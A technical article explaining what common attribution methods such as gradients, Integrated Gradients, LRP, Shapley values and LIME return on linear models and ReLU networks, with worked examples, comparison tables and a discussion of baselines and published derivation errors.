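# What linear models show about the faithfulness of attribution methods

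## Attribution maps, linear models and the problem of checking an explanation

An attribution method scores each input feature of a machine learning model for its part in one prediction. The features may be pixels, words, symptoms or electrode readings. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives the example of a model that predicts flu from a patient's record. A method might give "sneeze" and "headache" positive scores and "no fatigue" a negative one, and a doctor could use these scores to decide whether to believe the model. The list of scores is an attribution map. For an image classifier, the map has the same shape as the image, and people usually view it as a heatmap.

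Researchers have proposed dozens of these methods, mostly for deep neural networks, and the methods often disagree. In *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory, Deng, Pei and colleagues (2025) show nine popular methods producing nine visibly different maps for the same photograph of a bird. They say it is still unresolved which methods, if any, reflect what the network actually does with its input. One way to make progress is to test the methods on a model simple enough that anyone can work out the answer by hand, usually a linear model.

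### Models, scores and gradients

A model here is a function that takes a list of numerical features x = (x₁, …, x_d) and returns a score S_c for each class c. For example, a classifier of handwritten digits might take the 784 pixels of a small grey image, return ten scores, and predict the digit with the highest score. Most classifiers then pass the scores through a softmax, which divides each exp(S_c) by the sum of these exponentials over all classes to give positive probabilities that add up to one. Attribution methods usually work on the score before the softmax because, as Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) explained in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, the probability of one class can rise merely because the scores of the others fall.

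The gradient of a score is the list of its partial derivatives, ∂S_c/∂x_i, one per feature. Each is the rate at which the score changes when feature i changes slightly and the others are held fixed. Backpropagation, also used to train the network, computes all of them in a single backward pass.

A linear model has the form f(x) = w·x + b, or w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b written out, where the w's are the weights and b is a constant called the bias. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, use the model capital = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂ to predict someone's capital in ten years from two investments. This formula describes the model completely. With $100,000 in the first investment and $1,000 in the second, the prediction is $115,000, of which $105,000 comes from the first and $10,000 from the second. Yet an extra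 dollar in the second would add almost ten times as much as one in the first.

Image networks rarely give every pixel its own weight. A convolutional layer has a small grid of weights, say three by three, called a kernel. The layer slides the kernel across the image, and at each position it multiplies the nine weights by the nine pixels underneath and adds up the results. The output is a new grid, called a feature map. Each number in it is a linear function of nine pixels, so a convolution is still a linear operation, with most weights at zero and the rest repeated across the image. The next step makes the network nonlinear. It is typically a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. On the backward pass, the gradient passes unchanged through a ReLU that had a positive input and stops at one that had a negative input. After many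 such layers, nobody can write the function as a readable list of weights.

### The main attribution methods

The gradient map is the oldest and simplest attribution method in common use. The score of feature i is ∂S_c/∂x_i. Simonyan and colleagues arrived at it from the linear model, where the size of a pixel's weight measures the pixel's importance. A deep network has no such weights, but a linear function approximates it close to any given image, and the weights of that function are the gradient. Simonyan and colleagues displayed the gradient's absolute values and called the result a saliency map. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still introduces the idea this way.

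Gradient maps of photographs tend to look speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) proposed SmoothGrad as a remedy. The method averages the gradient maps of many copies of the input, each with random noise added. The researchers saw little further change beyond about 50 copies.

Input-times-gradient multiplies each partial derivative by the feature's value, x_i · ∂S_c/∂x_i. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) motivates the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. Zero is the baseline here, a reference input that stands for "feature absent". Smilkov and colleagues point out that if black has the value 0, every pixel of a black ball on a white background gets a score of zero, even when the classifier recognises the ball correctly.

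Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, made the baseline explicit. They argue that when people blame something on a cause, they compare what happened with what would have happened without it. For images, they suggest a black picture as the baseline. Their method, Integrated Gradients, multiplies the difference between the input and the baseline by the gradient averaged along the straight line between them. They illustrate the need for averaging with the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although the output is 1 higher than at the baseline x = 0. Between 0 and 2, the slope is 1 for half the distance and 0 for the other half, so the average is ½. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the full rise in the output.

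Occlusion, which needs no gradients, replaces one feature or one patch of an image with the baseline, runs the model again and records how far the score drops. This takes one run per feature or patch, and Ancona and colleagues show that the map changes with the size of the patch. Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, account for how a feature's effect may depend on which others are present. The calculation starts from the baseline and switches the features to their actual values one after another. The Shapley value of feature i is the change in output when that feature is switched, averaged over all possible orders. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features and far too many orders to average over, so in practice people approximate. *Building Bridges, Not Walls* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) names Kernel SHAP as the approximation that became popular.

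Another family of methods works backwards from the output. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides up the output score layer by layer. Each unit divides its share among the units that feed it, and the total stays the same from layer to layer. Many rules satisfy that constraint; the basic one divides in proportion to activation times weight. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) presents DeepLIFT, which instead works with the differences between the values of the output and every unit along the way and their values on a reference input (the paper's term for a baseline). A unit can then pass on a contribution even where its gradient is zero.

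Two methods are specific to certain architectures. Guided Backprop computes a gradient but also sets negative values to zero at each ReLU during the backward pass. Grad-CAM computes the gradient only back to a late convolutional layer, averages it over each feature map to get one weight per map, and keeps the positive part of the weighted sum of the maps as a coarse heatmap.

LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, treats the model as a black box. It makes copies of the input with some words or image patches missing and runs the model on them. It then fits a small linear model to the outputs, counting the copies closest to the original most, and uses the linear model's weights as the scores.

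### Why a map on a deep network is hard to check

Faithfulness is agreement between an attribution map and what the model's function does. The obvious test would be to compare the map with a correct explanation of the model's output, but nobody has that explanation for a deep network, which is why the map is needed.

Smilkov and colleagues considered two explanations for the speckle in gradient maps. The scattered pixels may really be central to the network's decision, in which case the map is faithful, or the raw gradient may be a poor measure of importance. They leaned towards the second explanation and had some evidence for it, since the partial derivatives for a single pixel changed sharply between two images that no human could tell apart. But they had no ground truth, so they had to judge their own method largely by eye, and they conceded that the smoother maps might have some other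 cause.

When an attribution map looks wrong, the fault may lie with the model or with the method. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The classifier got 94% of unseen posts right, but LIME highlighted the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". They blamed the classifier, and they were probably right, since "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. But that evidence came from counting words in the data. Nobody had checked LIME's scores against the classifier's own function, and most images have no equivalent of a word to count.

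Automatic tests have similar problems. One popular test deletes the highest-scoring pixels and measures how far the class score falls. Sundararajan and colleagues object that the altered picture may resemble nothing in the training data, so the score may fall for that reason alone. Another test measures how much of the map lies inside a box that a person has drawn around the object. It penalises a faithful map whenever the network uses the surroundings, such as the leaf under a butterfly. Sundararajan and colleagues report that every empirical test they could think of failed to separate artefacts of altering the data from faults in the model and faults in the attribution method. Human judgement doesn't solve the problem either, because, as Ancona and colleagues note, people favour maps that match their expectations over maps that may reflect the network more closely. Eight years later, Deng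 and colleagues found that no evaluation strategy was widely accepted and that different strategies often led to very different conclusions.

The weights and bias of a linear model fully specify its function, and anyone can read them. If an attribution map misrepresents their effect, the attribution method is at fault, because the model has no hidden behaviour that could explain the discrepancy.

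A second advantage of linear models is that features don't interact, so there is no dispute about how to divide credit between them. Moving feature i away from its baseline changes the output by w_i times the distance moved, whatever the values of the other features. When features do interact, the right attribution can be unclear even if the function is fully known. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂) at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, with a baseline of zero. Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller input. The Shapley value gives each feature ½, because the output stays at zero until both inputs have been raised from the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

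Linear models are a useful test of attribution methods, even though nobody needs such a method to explain one, because the methods are extensions of the linear case. Simonyan and colleagues derived the gradient map from it, Bach and colleagues used it to give a first intuition of what relevance means, and Sundararajan and colleagues started from practitioners' habit of debugging linear models by multiplying coefficients by feature values. A linear model is also a very small neural network, so a claim about all networks has to hold for it. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) write in *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks* that explanation methods "should work reliably in the limit of simplicity, the linear models". A failure on a linear model refutes a general claim about a method, but a success doesn't show that the method works on deep networks, because the methods differ largely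 in how they treat ReLUs and other nonlinear steps, which a linear model doesn't have.

### True to the model or true to the data

Suppose a cook weighs a bowl with flour in it, then weighs the bowl empty. The amount of flour is the first reading minus the second, which is a linear model with coefficients 1 and −1. The answer would be wrong without the weight of the empty bowl, even though that weight is unrelated to the amount of flour, since a heavy bowl can hold a little flour or a lot.

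A map that marks both readings as important is therefore faithful, and someone who concludes from it that heavy bowls go with small amounts of flour has made a mistake about kitchens. Whether a map is true to the function is one question. Whether it marks features that are related to the label, the thing the model is meant to predict, is another, and a map can pass on the first and fail on the second. (Statisticians call a feature like the empty bowl's weight a suppressor variable.)

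Both questions matter in practice. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) contrasts a surgeon, who must know which brain tissue supports a function before cutting, with the builder of a brain-computer interface, who mainly needs to decode the patient's mental state accurately. The builder can use any weights that decode accurately, but a surgeon who treated the same weights as a map of the brain might cut in the wrong place and miss the right one.

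Haufe and colleagues developed the linear argument in that paper. Brain researchers had long compared each measurement channel with the task separately. They later adopted classifiers that combine all the channels, which cancels noise and picks up weaker signals, and many began to read the classifier's weights as showing where in the brain the process under study takes place. Haufe and colleagues argued against this reading. They focused on linear classifiers because these were already popular in the field and often about as accurate as nonlinear ones, but they warned that nonlinear models have the same problem.

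Kindermans and colleagues brought the argument to neural networks, using a linear model and artificial data that they generated by a linear recipe. Knowing the weights is enough to decide whether a map is true to the function, but to decide whether it marks features related to the label, one must also know how the data were generated. When Kindermans and colleagues write that several popular methods do not give the "theoretically correct explanation" of a linear model, they mean correct about the signal in the data. The phrase can mislead, because a map that fails by that standard may still reproduce the weights exactly.

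Ancona and colleagues, in the same year, were concerned only with the function. They had a handful of methods that worked very differently but produced similar-looking maps, and they wanted to prove when the methods agree. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, started with experiments. They replaced the trained weights of image networks with random ones and compared the maps before and after. Some of the results surprised them, so they analysed a linear model and a network with a single convolutional layer mathematically to find out why the maps had behaved as they did.

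## What each method returns on a linear model

For a linear model f(x) = w·x + b and an input x to explain, almost every attribution method reduces to a formula that takes a few lines to derive. Our running example has weights w = (2, −1, 0.5), bias b = 1 and input x = (1, 3, 4). The output is 2 − 3 + 2 + 1 = 2. With all three features at zero, the output is just the bias, 1.

### Gradients and noisy gradients

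The derivative of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b with respect to x_i is w_i, because only the term w_i x_i contains x_i. The gradient map is therefore the list of weights, (2, −1, 0.5) in the example, and it is the same for every input.

The gradient is w at every noisy copy of the input, so SmoothGrad's average is also w, as Adebayo and colleagues note. Their appendix also describes VarGrad, which takes the variance of these gradients instead of their average. Because the gradients are all the same, VarGrad gives every feature a score of zero, whether its weight is 1,000 or 0. These scores correctly show that the gradient doesn't change near the input, but they don't measure how much each feature matters.

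Sources disagree about what Guided Backprop returns on a linear model. Adebayo and colleagues leave it out of their linear analysis because they consider it undefined there. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) treat it as equal to the gradient in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, because it differs from the gradient only in setting negative values to zero at ReLUs, which a linear model lacks. Either way, a linear model can't test that step. Grad-CAM needs a convolutional layer, so it has no counterpart here.

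### Differences from a baseline

Input-times-gradient gives w_i x_i, or (2, −3, 2) in the example.

Integrated Gradients needs a baseline x′. The gradient is w everywhere on the line from x′ to x, so its average is also w, and the score of feature i is w_i(x_i − x′_i). With a zero baseline, this is again w_i x_i.

Occlusion gives the same formula. Replacing x_i by x′_i changes only one term of the sum, so the output falls by w_i x_i − w_i x′_i. If the method covers a patch of pixels, the output falls by the sum of those pixels' individual scores, whatever the size of the patch.

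DeepLIFT compares an input x with a reference input x′. Subtracting a linear model's output at x′ from its output at x cancels the bias and leaves the sum of w_i(x_i − x′_i). *Not Just a Black Box* uses this subtraction to show that DeepLIFT's multiplier, the number by which it multiplies a feature's difference from the reference, is the feature's weight.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output f(x) and gives feature i the share w_i x_i / (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …). Without a bias, the denominator is f(x), so it cancels and leaves w_i x_i. With a bias, the scores depend on whether the denominator includes it. In the example, the weighted inputs add up to 1, but the output is 2. If the denominator includes the bias, as *Not Just a Black Box* and Ancona and colleagues assume, the scores are still (2, −3, 2) and LRP assigns the remaining 1 to the bias. If it doesn't, LRP divides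 the whole output among the three features, and the scores are (4, −6, 4). With the same bias, weighted inputs that added up to 0.01 would inflate every score by a factor of 101.

The agreement between these methods is no coincidence. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, start from three requirements:

- The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), which is completeness.
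- A feature that never affects the output scores zero.
- The map for a sum of models is the sum of their maps.

A linear model is a sum of one-feature models plus a constant. In the model that uses only feature i, the other features score zero, so by completeness, feature i receives the whole difference in output, w_i(x_i − x′_i). Adding the maps gives the formula above, so every method that meets all three requirements must return it.

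Taimeskhanov and Garreau conclude from this that the requirements are too restrictive, and they keep only the third. One of the methods they build instead scores the first of two features, each between 0 and 1, by averaging the model's output over all values of the second. For the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₂, this method gives feature 1 a score of ½, although the output doesn't depend on it. At least for linear models, the restrictive requirements seem the better choice.

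### Shapley values

With a single baseline, switching feature i from its baseline value to its actual value adds w_i(x_i − x′_i) no matter when in the order it happens, so the average over all orders is also w_i(x_i − x′_i).

Most people who use Shapley values replace the single baseline with a dataset. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) introduced the SHAP version, which uses the expected output when only some of the features are known. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) derives the score for a linear model with independent features as follows. Let μ_j be the average of feature j. A known feature adds w_j x_j to the expected output, and an unknown one adds w_j μ_j. Learning the value of feature i changes the expected output by w_i(x_i − μ_i), no matter which other features are known. Every term in the Shapley average equals this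 number, so the score does too. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) starts from this result in its analysis of correlated features.

Suppose the feature averages in the example are (2, 1, 2). The scores become (−2, −2, 1), which add up to −3, the output of 2 minus the average output of 5. The SHAP paper makes a small error here by giving the constant added to the scores as b. The total equals f(x) only if the constant is the average output, b + w·μ. The two constants are equal when, for example, every feature has an average of zero.

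*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) points out that the same formula holds for correlated features, as long as the method fills in the unknown features without regard to the known ones. Otherwise, the scores also depend on the correlations. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, add that on a linear model the dataset version gives the same scores as a single baseline with every feature at its average. They trained a linear model to predict the progress of diabetes from ten measurements of each patient. Training set seven of the ten weights to zero, and Shapley values with a baseline gave those seven features scores of zero.

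### LIME

LIME fits its own linear model to the outputs. If it used the raw feature values, it would return w, because a linear model's outputs lie exactly on a plane and least squares would find that plane. But the usual version for tabular data divides each feature's range into bins, four by default. For each random copy of the input, LIME's linear model uses only whether each feature's value falls in the same bin as the original value.

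Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, worked out the coefficients that result when the copies follow a normal distribution and those closer to the input count more. Their formula contains error functions and exponentials, but it simplifies to

w_i × (average of x_i inside the bin − average of x_i outside the bin),

with both averages taken over the weighted copies. They call it good news that the coefficients are proportional to the gradient. That is true of each feature separately, but the factor differs between features and can even be negative. If the input lies in the lowest bin and all copies count about equally, the average inside the bin is below the average outside it, and a feature with a positive weight gets a negative score. So this version of LIME is closer to a difference from a baseline than to a list of weights.

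The factor can also be zero. If a feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its value in the input is 0.5, the bin runs from 0 to about 0.67. LIME's bandwidth setting controls how quickly the copies lose weight with distance. At a bandwidth of about 0.7, the two averages coincide, and the feature gets a score of zero however large its weight in the model is. Garreau and von Luxburg warn that changing a parameter can make an important feature disappear. Their follow-up, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), analysed the default implementation and found that it does ignore the features that the model ignores.

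By default, LIME for images replaces each patch it removes with the patch's average colour. On a linear model, each patch left in place then adds a fixed amount to the output, the sum of w_i(x_i − r_i) over its pixels, where r is the replacement image. The fit recovers this amount as the patch's score. A patch of uniform colour therefore scores zero whatever its weights, since LIME replaces it with itself. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) gives the score as the sum of weight times pixel value over each patch, which is the case of a black replacement. The paper also reports experiments in which LIME's scores for sufficiently smooth models resemble those of Integrated Gradients summed over each patch.

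### Sensitivities and contributions

The table lists the formulas. x′ is the baseline, which is zero in the example, and μ is the list of feature averages, (2, 1, 2) as before.

| Method | Score of feature i | Example | Family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad | w_i | (2, −1, 0.5) | sensitivity |
| VarGrad | 0 | (0, 0, 0) | neither |
| Input-times-gradient | w_i x_i | (2, −3, 2) | contribution |
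| LRP (no bias, or bias in the denominator) | w_i x_i | (2, −3, 2) | contribution |
| Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, occlusion, Shapley values with a baseline | w_i(x_i − x′_i) | (2, −3, 2) | contribution |
| Shapley values with independent features | w_i(x_i − μ_i) | (−2, −2, 1) | contribution |
| LIME for images | w_i(x_i − r_i), summed over a patch | (2, −3, 2) with one feature per patch and r = 0 | contribution |
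| LIME for tables | w_i times a factor that depends on x_i and the settings | varies | in between |

A sensitivity is the change in output per unit of a feature. A contribution is the part of f(x) − f(x′) that comes from the feature. In the example, feature 1 has the largest sensitivity, but feature 2 has the largest contribution in absolute terms. The contributions add up to 1, which is f(x) − f(0). The sensitivities need not add up to any particular value, since each has its own unit.

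Ancona and colleagues call the two families local and global attribution. In their example of two investments, someone with one more dollar to invest needs the sensitivities (1.05 and 10), and someone who wants to know where the $115,000 comes from needs the contributions ($105,000 and $10,000). (The paper misprints the second contribution as $1,000, which would leave $9,000 unexplained.) They also write that the two converge when the model is linear, which is hard to reconcile with an example where they rank the investments in opposite orders. A linear model is special because the same weight predicts the effect of large changes as well as small ones.

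Gradient maps and Integrated Gradients maps are both faithful to the model, so a disagreement between them is not evidence that either method is wrong. This also holds for deep networks.

### Two published errors

Completeness is a quick check on formulas like these, and it exposes mistakes in two of the papers that apply attribution methods to linear models.

Adebayo and colleagues give the result of Integrated Gradients as w_i(x_i − x′_i)/2. In the example this would be (1, −1.5, 1), which adds up to ½ instead of 1. They mistakenly integrate αw from 0 to 1 instead of w, where α is the position along the line from baseline to input. The extra factor α appears if one differentiates f(x′ + α(x − x′)) with respect to x, but the definition uses the gradient of f at the point on the line.

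The preprint still contains the halved formula, but none of its results depend on the factor of ½. The factor is the same for every feature, so it doesn't change the rankings, and the researchers rescale their maps before displaying them. They use the formula to argue that Integrated Gradients returns a noisy version of the input on a linear model with random weights. With a zero baseline, this is true with or without the ½.

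Wilming and colleagues make a more serious mistake. Their equation 27 amounts to w_i(x_i² − x′_i²)/2, the result of integrating w_i x_i instead of w_i. In the example it gives (1, −4.5, 4), which also happens to add up to ½. Features 1 and 3 contribute 2 each, but the formula gives feature 3 four times the score of feature 1. It also gives the values 3 and −3 the same score, although their contributions from a zero baseline have opposite signs.

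The preprint's appendix derives many of the other results but not this one, and the text doesn't correct it. The correct answer follows from the paper's formula for Shapley values with independent features, which is right. When the features average zero, as they do in the paper's data, that formula must agree with Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline.

Wilming and colleagues conclude that Integrated Gradients gives a non-zero score to a feature that the model uses but that has no relation to the label, for any baseline that differs from the input. This holds under the correct formula, where the score is non-zero whenever the feature has a non-zero weight and differs from its own baseline value. Under their own formula, the conclusion would fail when the baseline value is −x_i, because the two squares cancel.

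### Shifting the inputs

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) raised an objection to contributions in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*. Adding the same vector m to every input and subtracting w·m from the bias leaves the predictions unchanged, since w·(x + m) + b − w·m = w·x + b. The weights and the gradient also stay the same. They argue that the attribution map should too, a requirement they call input invariance.

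With m = (1, 1, 1), the input in the example becomes (2, 4, 5) and the bias becomes −0.5. The output is still 2 and the gradient is still (2, −1, 0.5), but input-times-gradient changes from (2, −3, 2) to (4, −4, 2.5). Features 1 and 2 now tie for the largest attribution in absolute value.

Kindermans and colleagues demonstrated the effect on a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLUs that recognised 98.3% of handwritten digits correctly. Black was 0 and white was 1 in the original data. They shifted these values to −1 and 0, and adjusted the biases of the first layer to match. The gradient maps stayed the same, but the maps from input-times-gradient, LRP and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline changed. Input-times-gradient changed because the digits are white on black, so after the shift a fully white stroke has the value 0 and its score is always 0.

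Someone can even choose a shift that produces the map they want. On a linear model, the shift m_i = s_i/w_i − x_i makes input-times-gradient return the scores s. In the example, m = (−1, −3, 14) turns the map into (0, 0, 9), and the output is still 2. Kindermans and colleagues applied this method to a drawing of a cat, limiting the shift to 0.3 per pixel so that the digit in the image stayed visible. The cat then appeared in the explanation of the digit for every contribution method they tried except one, which takes its reference point from the covariance of the data.

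The obvious reply is that the baseline is also an input, so it has to shift with the others. An input of zero in the shifted data corresponds to (−1, −1, −1) in the original data. With that baseline, Integrated Gradients on the original model returns (4, −4, 2.5), the same map that looked like an error. Keeping the baseline at zero after the shift had therefore changed the question being asked about the model. If the baseline instead moves from x′ to x′ + m, the difference between input and baseline stays the same, and so does the map.

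Kindermans and colleagues' results support this. When they used the darkest pixel value in the data as the baseline, it moved from 0 to −1 with the data, and the two maps agreed. When they shifted the data by a picture of a checkered box, the maps disagreed. But they had kept a baseline of uniform colour, whereas the shift would have added the checkered box to a black image.

Sundararajan and Najmi state the reply as an axiom, Affine Scale Invariance, which requires the scores to stay the same when a feature's zero point or unit changes and the input, baseline and function are adjusted to match. Six years before the objection, *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) had proved this property for a family of methods that includes the cost-sharing rules behind Integrated Gradients and Shapley values. The core of the proof is that stretching a feature by a factor c multiplies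 its distance from the baseline by c and divides the slope by c, so the product of the two doesn't change.

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) motivates the axiom with temperature scales. Suppose a shop's daily ice cream sales are 10 times the temperature in Celsius plus 50. Today it is 25°C, and the baseline is a day at 15°C, so the temperature contributes 100 sales. In Fahrenheit, the weight is about 5.56 and the temperatures are 77 and 59, so the contribution is still 100. Input-times-gradient gives 250 in Celsius and about 428 in Fahrenheit. The gradient also changes, from 10 to about 5.56, so a method can pass the shift test and still depend on an arbitrary choice of unit.

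I think the objection is therefore a good practical warning rather than a refutation of contributions.

Input-times-gradient and LRP have a fixed baseline of zero. Image preprocessing often subtracts the average colour, which makes zero close to grey instead of black. A reader who assumes the baseline is black will then misread the attribution map.

### Choosing a baseline

Kindermans and colleagues are also right that the methods don't determine the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues advise checking that the model's score at the baseline is close to zero, so that the contributions add up to the output. On a linear model with three features, a plane of baselines meets this condition. In the example, (−0.5, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) both have an output of exactly zero. The first gives contributions of (3, −3, 2) and the second gives (2, −2, 2). Both add up to 2, but by absolute value, feature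 3 is the least important with the first baseline and ties with the others with the second.

An all-zeros baseline is common, but *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) shows that it can give strange results because the meaning of zero can be arbitrary. If the features include height and weight, for instance, each person is compared with someone of zero height and weight. With averages as the baseline, a person of average height and weight gets a score of zero for both features, which makes more sense if the goal is to explain how that person differs from others.

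The purpose of the explanation can determine the choice of baseline. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of a rejected loan applicant, for whom an explanation based on age is of little use. If the baseline has the same age as the applicant, age contributes nothing, and the whole difference in the model's output is attributed to features the applicant could change. If no baseline stands out, they suggest averaging the attribution scores over many baselines. On a linear model, this gives the same result as using the average of those baselines.

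### A sigmoid on top

A two-class classifier often passes the score z = w·x + b through a sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), to get a probability. In the example, the score of 2 becomes a probability of 0.881 and the baseline score of 1 becomes 0.731, so the difference to explain is now 0.150. With the same zero baseline, the methods return the following attributions for the probability.

| Method | Scores | Sum |
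|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (0.210, −0.105, 0.052) | – |
| Input-times-gradient | (0.210, −0.315, 0.210) | 0.105 |
| Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT | (0.299, −0.449, 0.299) | 0.150 |
| Shapley values | (0.271, −0.392, 0.271) | 0.150 |
| Occlusion | (0.381, −0.113, 0.381) | 0.649 |

The sigmoid multiplies the gradient by p(1 − p), where p is the probability. This factor is 0.105 here and shrinks to 0.00005 at a score of 10, so the gradient almost vanishes when the model is confident, but the proportions between features don't change. Integrated Gradients also keeps the proportions, because the score changes at a constant rate along the line from baseline to input, so the sigmoid's average slope is the same for every feature. That average slope is the change in probability divided by the change in score, which DeepLIFT also uses as its multiplier.

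Occlusion reverses the ranking, so feature 2, which has the largest contribution to the score, has the smallest effect on the probability. Removing it raises the score from 2 to 5, but the probability rises only to 0.993 because it was already high. Removing feature 1 lowers the score to 0 and the probability to 0.5. The effects add up to more than four times the actual difference. A single nonlinear step is enough to make the contribution methods disagree, which fits Ancona and colleagues' proof that the methods they studied match the effect of every possible removal only on linear models.

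For a related reason, *Not Just a Black Box* recommends explaining the score before the sigmoid. Suppose a model adds two features and applies a sigmoid, and the baseline is zero. If one feature is 100 and the other is 0, DeepLIFT gives the first a contribution of 0.5 to the probability. If both are 100, each gets 0.25, even though the first feature contributes 100 to the score before the sigmoid in both cases.

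With more than two classes and a softmax, even the pre-softmax scores are partly arbitrary. A feature with the same weight for every class shifts all the scores equally and has no effect on the probabilities, yet it gets a contribution to each score. The same paper proposes subtracting the feature's average weight over all classes from each of its weights, which leaves the probabilities unchanged and gives such a feature a contribution of zero.

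Shapley values computed from a dataset also depend on which output of the model is being explained. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) compares explanations of the score, the probability and the yes-or-no decision for a model with two independent, normally distributed features. For the score, only a feature's distance from its average matters. For the probability, the spread of the features matters too, because learning one feature's value reduces the uncertainty about the score, and the sigmoid is curved. A feature exactly at its average contributes nothing to the score but can have a non-zero Shapley value for the probability.

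## How far a deep ReLU network is linear

A deep ReLU network is piecewise linear. Its input space divides into regions, and within each region the output is exactly a weight vector times the input plus a constant. The formulas for linear models therefore apply as long as the input stays within one region. How much we can learn from them about the network depends on how large the regions are and how much the weights change from one region to the next.

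### One linear function per region

In a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs and a single output, the hidden units first compute z = Wx + b, where each row of the matrix W holds one unit's weights and the vector b holds the biases. The output layer multiplies the ReLU outputs by weights v and adds a constant c, so f(x) = v·ReLU(Wx + b) + c.

Applying a ReLU is the same as multiplying its input by 1 or 0. Let D be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on at input x and a 0 for each unit that is off. This matrix records the activation pattern, and it lets us write the ReLU as a multiplication:

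f(x) = v·D(Wx + b) + c = (WᵀDv)·x + (v·Db + c)

D stays the same until some unit switches on or off. Until then, the network is a linear model whose weights, WᵀDv, are its gradient. The first term is therefore the sum of the input-times-gradient scores. The second term is the sum of each active unit's bias times that unit's output weight, plus c.

For example, take the network

f(x₁, x₂) = 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + 3·ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂) + 1

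at x = (3, 2). The first unit receives 4 and is on. The second receives −1 and is off. The output is 8 + 0 + 1 = 9. Only the first unit contributes to the gradient, which is (2, 2), so the input-times-gradient scores are (6, 4). They add up to 10. The bias terms are 2 × (−1) + 1 = −1, and 10 − 1 is the output, 9.

A deeper network has one such 0/1 matrix per layer, and the gradient becomes the product W₁ᵀD₁W₂ᵀD₂…v. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) proved in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* that the output still splits exactly into the input-times-gradient scores plus one term per bias, b_j · ∂f/∂b_j. The same argument covers convolutions and average pooling, because they are linear. Batch normalization, which rescales a unit's input using averages from the training data, is also linear after training, but it adds its own constants. Srinivas and Fleuret observed that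 these constants are often much larger than the explicit biases. Input-times-gradient may therefore account for only part of a practical network's output.

A linear region is the set of inputs that share an activation pattern. Within the region, the input z_j to every ReLU is a linear function of x, so requiring z_j to keep its sign restricts x to one side of a flat boundary. *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2019) describes the resulting region as a convex polyhedron. The distance from x to the nearest boundary is the smallest |z_j| / ‖∇z_j‖ over all units. In the example, this ratio is 4/√2 ≈ 2.83 for the first unit and 1/√5 ≈ 0.45 for the second, so the input can move about 0.45 in any direction before the weights (2, 2) stop being correct.

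### LRP becomes input-times-gradient

On a ReLU network, the basic rule of layer-wise relevance propagation gives the same scores as input-times-gradient, although it doesn't compute a gradient. *Not Just a Black Box* proves this by following the relevance through two layers. Unit j passes a fraction a_i w_ij / z_j of its relevance to unit i in the layer below, where a_i is unit i's activation, w_ij is the weight between them, and z_j is unit j's value before the ReLU. If unit j is on, z_j equals its activation a_j. But a_j is also in the numerator of the fraction that unit j received from the layer above, so the two cancel. This leaves the input value multiplied by the weights along each path through active units, and summing these products over all paths gives the input times the gradient.

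In the example, LRP starts with the output of 9 and assigns 8 to the first hidden unit and 1 to the output bias. The unit received 3 + 2 − 1 = 4, so x₁ gets three quarters of the 8, x₂ gets half, and the unit's own bias gets minus one quarter. The scores for x₁ and x₂ are again (6, 4).

Ancona and colleagues show why this works for ReLUs in particular. They prove that LRP multiplies the input by a modified gradient, in which the ratio of output to input replaces the slope of each nonlinear function. For a ReLU, the ratio and the slope are both 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. For a sigmoid with an input of 0.01, the ratio is about 50 and the slope is about 0.25. In their experiments, LRP failed to produce meaningful maps on networks with sigmoids.

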